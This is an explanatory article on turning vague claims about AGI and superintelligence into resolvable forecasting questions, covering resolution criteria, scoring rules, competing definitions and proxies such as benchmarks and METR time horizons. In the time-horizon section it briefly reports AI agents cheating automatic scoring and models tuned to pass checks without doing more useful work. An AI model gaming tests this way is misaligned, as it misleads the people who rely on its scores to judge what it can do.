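# Turning vague claims about superintelligence into questions that can be resolved

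## What separates a claim about superintelligence from a question with an answer

A forecasting question about superintelligence is a statement about the future of artificial intelligence that people can check by a set date, using a procedure they agreed on in advance. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Researchers, investors and governments variously claim that it is a few years off, that it will come suddenly, or that it will never come. Most of these claims are too vague for any event to prove them right or wrong, so nobody can tell afterwards whose judgment deserved trust. Operationalization means replacing such a claim with one that people can check in this way. Its tools come from weather forecasting, decision analysis and the study of expert judgment, and forecasters have applied them to AI for about a decade.

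Vagueness is already a problem in claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence that roughly means AI as capable as humans across most cognitive work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed the briefing by welcoming them to the AGI era. When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, read as an admission that AGI is now a marketing term. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted that "AGI has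 arrived." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), from the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal in the field, also quotes Brockman as saying in an interview that "we're there," and notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

The two sides in the quarrel that followed hardly disagreed about what Astra could do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one test setup Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Brockman posted that the benchmark was saturated, meaning that the best systems now score too high to be compared on it. ARC Prize, which built the benchmark, agreed that Astra had passed it but wrote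 that it was "not claiming that it is AGI." It uses that term only for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover a small, well-defined part of that.

Others drew different conclusions from the same results. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian trade magazine, that he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney rejected the claim because, she said, there is no stable definition to judge it by. The consultancy Forrester titled its verdict *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Brockman and Walsh could agree on every score, demonstration and failure and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

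The AGI Society tried to advance the argument by comparing Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. Its list includes Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by text alone, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", and a ten-task test by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. For the Imitation Game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the other proposed dimensions.

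The society also noticed that it was unclear which system was under discussion. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof, which Astra then formalized and checked. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote. If the proof holds, it is weak evidence that Astra is AGI and rather better evidence for Brockman's version of the claim, that OpenAI has reached AGI. Filling in every row of the comparison would not have ended the dispute, because the society found no generally accepted test for AGI and therefore no agreement on which rows should count.

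Better wording would not remove every disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that definitions account for some of the dispute over AGI timelines. But they also found wide disagreement about timelines and risk among colleagues with the same background, employer and evidence. These remaining disagreements are the ones worth having, because once two forecasters accept the same question, their forecasts differ only if they expect different things to happen.

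### The parts of a question

Huang had given a more checkable answer in March 2026. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion within five to twenty years, and Huang said that it could already. Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Huang then hedged, noting that Fridman had said a billion, "and you didn't say forever." Few AI researchers accept a company's value as a measure of general intelligence, but Fridman's test is much easier to check than "AGI has arrived". Huang's hedge exposed a weakness in the test, which doesn't specify how long the company must remain worth $1 billion.

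Roytburg (2026) observed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post no longer included the yardstick. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) reports that he had dismissed the milestone as senseless on an earnings call between the two declarations.

Turning Fridman's test into a question that someone could settle means filling in five parts.

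- The event. Gil Luria, an analyst who spoke to Roytburg, mentioned two candidates: a billion-dollar business that one person builds with an AI model, and one that an AI agent builds alone. These could happen years apart, and the question has to pick one.
- The threshold. A billion dollars could mean the valuation in a private funding round or the value of all shares on a stock exchange. To close Huang's loophole, the writer also has to say how long the company must hold that value.
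- The date. "Five to twenty years" is a range. A question needs a last day, such as December 31, 2028.
- The source. Somebody has to establish that the event happened: a stock exchange, a regulator's register, a named news agency.
- The fallback rule. The source may go silent, close down or contradict itself. The writer can name a second source, hand the decision to a judge, or provide for annulment, which closes the question without an answer so that no forecast on it counts.

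A first draft might read: "By December 31, 2028, will a company founded and run by an AI agent, with no human employees, have kept a stock-market value of at least $1 billion for 90 consecutive days, according to the exchange that lists it? If the exchange publishes no figures, three judges named in the question will decide." Such text forms the resolution criteria, the written rules for what outcome settles the question, by what date and according to what source.

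The draft above is still ambiguous. Question writers check for ambiguity with the clairvoyance test, which goes back to Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis at Stanford. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows the whole future, but cannot read your mind, could answer it without asking what you meant. The draft fails because, if the company had no employees and eleven human contractors, she would have to ask whether contractors count. She could not even begin to answer "Will AGI arrive by the end of 2026?" OpenAI has at times described AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Johnson responded by asking "Which humans? Smarter at what?", and the clairvoyant would have to ask the same questions.

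A question with a numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. The clairvoyant could not answer "Will GPT-6 Astra score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3?" without knowing which test setup is meant. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a second setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch material gave 98.6%, which matches one of ARC Prize's runs with the second setup. The answer is therefore no with the first setup and yes with the second, and a casual reader might not think to specify which one applies.

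The test can also pass questions that people have no way to settle, because the clairvoyant can see information that they can't get. For example, she may know whether an unreleased model in a company's data center passed a certain evaluation last Tuesday, while no one else can find out. The question should therefore specify from the start which source will be used to settle it.

### Probabilities and scores

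Once the question is fixed, the forecaster still has to give a probability, because a verbal phrase can mean very different odds to different people and can't be scored. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior figure in the office that produced the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%, though they had all approved the same sentence. Brockman's remark that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, which Forlini quotes, could cover just as wide a range.

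The most common score for forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For example, someone who in August 2026 gave an 80% chance that Astra would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in the setup that preserves its reasoning would get (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, because the event happened. If the question had specified the standard setup, the outcome would have been 0 and the score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, so the same 80% forecast is either much better or much worse than that, depending on the setup. If the question doesn't specify a setup, there is no fact about which score is correct.

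Squaring the error has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She has no control over the last term. The term before it is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70%, honesty gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while rounding up to 100% gives 0.30. A scoring rule is called proper if honesty gives the best expected score. (Proper scores are usually defined so that forecasters maximize them, but the Brier score is a penalty, so they minimize it.) The unsquared distance from the outcome is not proper. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would learn to exaggerate.

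A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is desirable, but it is easy to achieve on its own. If fifty of a hundred questions resolve yes, someone who says 50% each time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 90% on fifty of them, of which 45 resolve yes, and 10% on the rest, of which five do, is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.09, because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Judging either quality takes many resolved questions, since one bad score may be bad luck, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

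Vague claims do nothing to reduce that shortage. A Brier score is calculated from a probability and an outcome, and "AGI has arrived" includes neither. Almost any news can also be taken as confirmation of such a claim. On the first trading day after Huang's post, CoreWeave, a computing company that supplies OpenAI, rose 15% and Nvidia fell 2%. Roytburg concluded that investors either did not believe Huang or had already priced AGI in. Both explanations are consistent with the claim, and a rise in Nvidia's shares would have been too.

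### Where the practice comes from

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did most to bring this discipline to world affairs. From the 1980s he asked experts on politics and economics for probabilities on questions with definite answers, then compared their forecasts with what happened. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts over about two decades, and on average they did worse than simple extrapolation. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament in which university-based teams competed to forecast geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won using forecasts from thousands of volunteers. It called the most accurate of them "superforecasters", and a company, Good Judgment, grew out of the project.

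Public forecasting platforms differ in what forecasters risk and who decides the answer. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and risk only their reputation, though some tournaments offer prize money, and the platform's staff settle the questions. Manifold uses play money, and the user who wrote a question usually settles it. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet real money, and a contract that pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of roughly 30% when it trades at 30 cents. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, settles its contracts using the sources named in their terms. Traders on Polymarket's main exchange bet in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. In most of that exchange's markets, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, and if a dispute over the outcome goes far enough, holders of a separate crypto token vote on it.

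### A claim to work on

People seriously make claims like "Once AI can do AI research, superintelligence will follow within two years." This sounds more exact than Huang's post because it includes a number, but the clairvoyant would still have to ask what nearly every word means.

- "Once": does the clock start when a laboratory's internal system first manages it, when the company announces it, or when outsiders confirm it? Months could separate these dates, out of a total of two years.
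- "AI": one model, or a thousand agents together with the engineers who direct them?
- "Can do": as well as which researchers, at what cost, and with how much help?
- "AI research": running experiments that a person designed, or also deciding which experiments deserve the computing time?
- "Superintelligence": better than humans by how much, at which tasks, and better than one expert or than a whole institution?
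- "Will": with 95% confidence, or 55%?
- "Follow": come later, or come as a result?

"Two years" is the only definite part of the claim, which gives no start date and does not define the event that ends the period. The claim also applies only if AI becomes able to do AI research. If that never happens, the claim is neither right nor wrong, and whoever made it has risked nothing.

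## Deciding what event the claim refers to

Of the five parts of a question, the event comes first, because the threshold, the date and the source all depend on it. The question writer goes back to whoever made the claim, or settles on the likeliest reading, and works through six points:

1. Is the claim about what AI can do, about people using it, or about its effect on society?
2. Which humans does the AI have to beat: the median person, an expert, the best in the world, or a whole institution?
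3. At which tasks?
4. At what cost, and how reliably?
5. Must one system do everything, or can many systems share the work?
6. Does a system count while only its developer has access to it?

Published definitions of AGI and superintelligence differ on all six points, and most of them leave at least one open.

### Capability, deployment and effect

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics on a large scale. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability, while economists usually forecast the transformation.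 A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

The stages can be decades apart. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across manufacturing as a whole. Sarma and colleagues think AI may not take that long, since companies can distribute software almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable AI might also speed up its own deployment. The choice of definition also matters to policy. In 2024 war games, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

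"Transformative AI" belongs to the last stage. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters have often taken this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The definition sets no level of ability, so whether the event happens depends on laws, electricity supply and customer demand as well as on the software. An AI could outperform every human at every task without being transformative if governments kept companies from using it.

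### Which humans, and which tasks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the word, uses it for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. In a 1998 paper, he compared it with "the best human brains". The later wording doesn't specify which humans he means, and neither version specifies how large the lead has to be. Adding a number doesn't always help. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). There is no unit of smartness, so nobody could tell when an AI had become a thousand times smarter than humans.

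Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* defines performance levels more exactly. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system at least as well as the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system at least as well as the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The framework uses the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that does so across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Levels of AGI* rates autonomy separately, on a scale from tool to agent.

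In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed comparing an AI with a single well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-tested psychological model of human intelligence, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, with severe deficits in long-term memory. An AI that retains nothing from one week to the next can't reach 100%, however much legal or scientific work it does. Under a definition based on jobs, the missing memory would matter only if it kept the AI from doing the work well.

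AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses two definitions based on work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include plumbing and surgery as well as office work.

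The most detailed definition of AGI appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the April–May 2026 wave of a recurring panel survey. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. It is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people get better at working with AI. The word "every" makes the definition stricter than it looks, because a system that falls short in a single occupation does not qualify.

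### Cost, reliability and access

Suppose an AI does a lawyer's work better than the lawyer but costs three times as much. It would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit but not AI Impacts' limit. The definitions from Bostrom, DeepMind and Hendrycks set no cost limit, so a system would count even if a single answer cost a million dollars.

Reliability gets less attention. An AI might prepare 97 of 100 tax returns better than an accountant and invent income on the other three. Whether it "outperforms" the accountant depends on whether the average or the worst case matters. In another question in the same survey, the institute avoided this problem by asking when an AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours.

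The answer can also depend on whether the claim refers to one system or many. Full automation of labor could use a different machine for each occupation, while the institute's definition requires one system that covers them all. Bostrom allows for a "collective superintelligence", made up of many lesser intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. Even if an AI were only as good as a capable researcher, and so no match for a university's best professor, a hundred thousand copies of it might together outperform any university.

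Finally, a company may have a system for months before customers do. For example, the unreleased model behind OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution cannot count as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition until OpenAI sells access to it. DeepMind's researchers judge a system by what it can do, whether or not it is deployed, so under their definition the model could count before release.

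| Definition | What has to happen | Humans to beat | Tasks | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | The capability exists | Humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all cognitive domains | None |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | The capability exists | Human workers | Every task, including physical ones | Cheaper than humans |
| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | The machines could be built | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than humans |
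| Transformative AI | Society changes | None named | None named | None |
| DeepMind's top level | The capability exists | Everyone | A wide range of non-physical tasks | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | The capability exists | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | The system is on sale | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in each desk occupation | Five times human cost |

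Even a careful definition can change when it is summarized. A footnote in the institute's summary describes the target as the first year in which an AI product beats "the top human performance" at the great majority of non-physical work tasks. That raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best human, and it omits both the cost limit and the requirement to cover every occupation. On DeepMind's scale, this is roughly the difference between an expert-level system and a superhuman one. Someone who read only the footnote would think the panel's AGI forecast was about something close to superintelligence.

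The forecast is also easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These years don't account for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. An expert who held both median views would give a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) that it happens by 2050.

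### How far wording moves the answers

AI Impacts' 2023 survey is the best evidence that the choice of event can affect a forecast more than anything the forecasters know. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and randomly assigned them to forecast either HLMI or full automation of labor. Within each group, some participants gave the years by which the event would have a given probability, and others gave the probabilities that it would happen by given years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

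| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These dates are three years old, so they are weak evidence of what researchers expect after the advances of 2026. The 69-year gap between them is still hard to explain. If occupations consist of tasks, then machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. HLMI should therefore come at the same time as full automation of labor, or later. The researchers put it decades earlier, as they did in 2022. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one group having more optimistic people.

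Sarma and colleagues explain it by saying that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation doesn't fit the definition, which only says that machines "could be built". AI Impacts also told both groups to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Participants may still have pictured real hospitals and law firms, with their unions, regulators and old software, when they read the word "occupation".

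Another possible explanation is the design of the questionnaire. Before forecasting when all labor would be automated, participants made forecasts for several occupations, including surgeon and one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have led them to give later dates. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, which could have made its dates earlier. Participants may also see an occupation as more than a list of tasks. Somebody has to notice what needs doing, coordinate it with other people and answer for the result, and few people would list those as tasks.

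The survey can't separate these explanations, because the definition, the preceding questions and the instructions all differed between the groups. The last explanation would make part of the gap a real difference in what people expect, while the others would make it an effect of presentation. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

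This makes it risky to compare headline dates from different surveys. AI Impacts' 2047 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 are close, but if both groups had held the same views about AI, the institute's date would probably have been well before 2047. The institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows a higher cost, so that milestone should come sooner, and its panel answered after nearly three more years of progress.

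### Words that drift

HLMI has referred to at least three different events. In a survey that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, it meant machines that match or beat a typical person in most professions. AI Impacts extended the definition to every task. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project (best known for its scenario *AI 2027*), uses the term for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes the physical work that AI Impacts included. Its forecasters gave a median of 2030. This differs from AI Impacts' 2047 partly because of the definition, but different people were also answering at a different time, and nobody can say how much each factor contributes. Even specialists confuse the definitions. The RAND review at one point attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to the dates from AI Impacts' survey.

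President Trump's executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Giella quotes the order's definition, which refers to the one that US law already had for AI: a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. An email spam filter fits that description, so superintelligence as the order defines it has existed for decades.

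Six days earlier, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) had covered a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence, which the sponsors treat as one type of AI. Under the order's definition, the proposed ban would appear to cover even spam filters.

Usage has been mixed since then. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu promised that Congress would reserve the new term for frontier language models that have reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or are close to it. That keeps the older meaning but makes it less precise, since a model can be close to the bar for years. Federal agencies use both terms, sometimes on the same page. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the order leaves existing statutes,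 regulations and contracts unchanged but directs the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition of Super Intelligence, so the official meaning may change again.

A change in how people use the word "superintelligence" can ruin a question that relies on it. Suppose someone had asked in August 2026, "Will a US government department announce a superintelligence program by the end of 2027?" A yes would have been startling at the time. The Department of Energy has since announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and a judge reading the question literally would have to resolve it as yes. Writing the definition into the question keeps its meaning fixed even if usage changes.

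### Three events behind one claim

"Once AI can do AI research, superintelligence will follow within two years" refers to two events, one that starts the two-year period and one that ends it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have defined two milestones that could start it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes an Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher is more demanding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Code is only part of AI research, so a company could reach the Automated Coder milestone while people still chose every experiment.

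With the six points filled in, the claim could mean any of these:

- Inside a laboratory: within 24 months of a company first having a Superhuman AI Researcher, some company has a single AI system, released or not, that greatly exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- On the market: within 24 months of the first commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile AI researcher on 90% of the job's non-physical tasks, a commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Both may cost up to five times as much as human labor.
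- As a collective: within 24 months of the first Automated Coder, a company has AI systems that together outperform any human research institution in virtually every field, even if none of them could do so alone.

These versions can have different answers. If a company builds a superintelligent system and keeps it for its own research, the laboratory version may come true while the market version fails. The collective version doesn't require any single system to be superintelligent, but its two-year period may start much earlier, so it could fail simply because time runs out.

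People who make the claim usually reason that AI systems that do AI research will build better ones, which will build better ones still. That process would happen inside companies and would not require a product launch, so the laboratory version is closest to what they mean. The market version would be a better question for someone worried about office jobs.

The laboratory version still contains the word "greatly". The AI Futures Project's forecasting model quantifies it by defining a superintelligence as leading the best humans by twice the margin by which they lead the median professional. Anyone could calculate that margin in chess, where players have ratings, but most cognitive work has no such rating.

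## Choosing something measurable to stand in for the claim

Nobody can directly measure whether a system greatly exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Question writers therefore use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the claim. Some proxies, such as test scores, measure what AI systems can do. Others measure effects on the economy or what investors expect.

Two questions expose most bad proxies:

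- How could the number rise without the thing it stands for?
- How could the thing arrive without the number rising?

A count of scientific papers written by AI could rise because people flood journals with worthless ones, or stay flat while a laboratory keeps a brilliant AI scientist to itself and publishes nothing. No proxy completely rules out both kinds of failure, so the writer has to judge which is more likely to happen before the question closes.

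### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks that a system gets right. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. The benchmark is now saturated, since a later model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

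Percentage scores can mislead long before a benchmark saturates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that when progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who looks only at the points gained will think little is happening until the score shoots up.

A score can also rise because a model has seen the questions or answers before, which researchers call contamination. FrontierMath can be used to check for this because OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, the opposite of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has every problem but not every solution, and the model solved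 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Because the model solved only seven problems in one Tier 4 group and eleven in the other, only severe contamination would have been detectable.

ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, is a more worrying case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the Astra model a score of 100%. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, the score falls to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have learned about the old flaws from public write-ups in its training data. The new version may also be harder, and we would need to know how people do on both versions to check that.

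Scores also depend on the test setup, or harness. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning, and the difference is largely due to what it could retain between moves. The amount of reasoning allowed matters too, but mostly in the standard harness, where ARC Prize measured 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. In the harness that preserves reasoning, every setting from medium upward scored at least 98.4%.

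OpenAI had run into the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that one setting retained the model's reasoning and the other condensed long conversations so that it could keep working. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol solved all six in OpenAI's. OpenAI's harness seems fairer for testing a claim about what AI can do, since human players also remember their reasoning. The official harness is better for comparing companies, because it tests every model the same way.

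A writer who avoids these problems still has to choose a benchmark, and that choice can settle the answer. In the results the AGI Society collected, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A question about "a score above 90% on a leading benchmark" could have resolved either way on the day of Astra's release.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

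1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

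where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. A question about time horizons therefore has to specify the success rate.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

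Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but METR can only measure them with the tasks it has. In January, METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on this suite, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

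In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present a METR suite with longer tasks, on which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with about six and a half months over the period since 2019. The post's title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and longer tasks solve only part of that problem. Much of research consists of choices that no program can score, so METR also had models design AI evaluations for its staff to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

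In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date on which a model crosses a given threshold by only a little over four months. This could ruin a question that closes in six months, but it matters much less for one that closes in 2030.

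A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that tasks get harder at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The most serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks are used. A developer who trains a model to pass automatic checks can raise its score without making its work more useful.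 METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and correct those results.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. But the comparison is weaker because Naam estimated the longer horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities. Critics have also noted that if more than a fifth of what employees ask for is impossible, no agent can reach 80%, however capable. Even so, a gap of 33 times is large enough to be a reason not to treat a horizon of 27 hours as three days of an employee's work.

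Time horizons have a further problem as a proxy for superintelligence. They measure tasks by how long people take to do them, and a superintelligent system would do things that no person could finish in any amount of time.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. The score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

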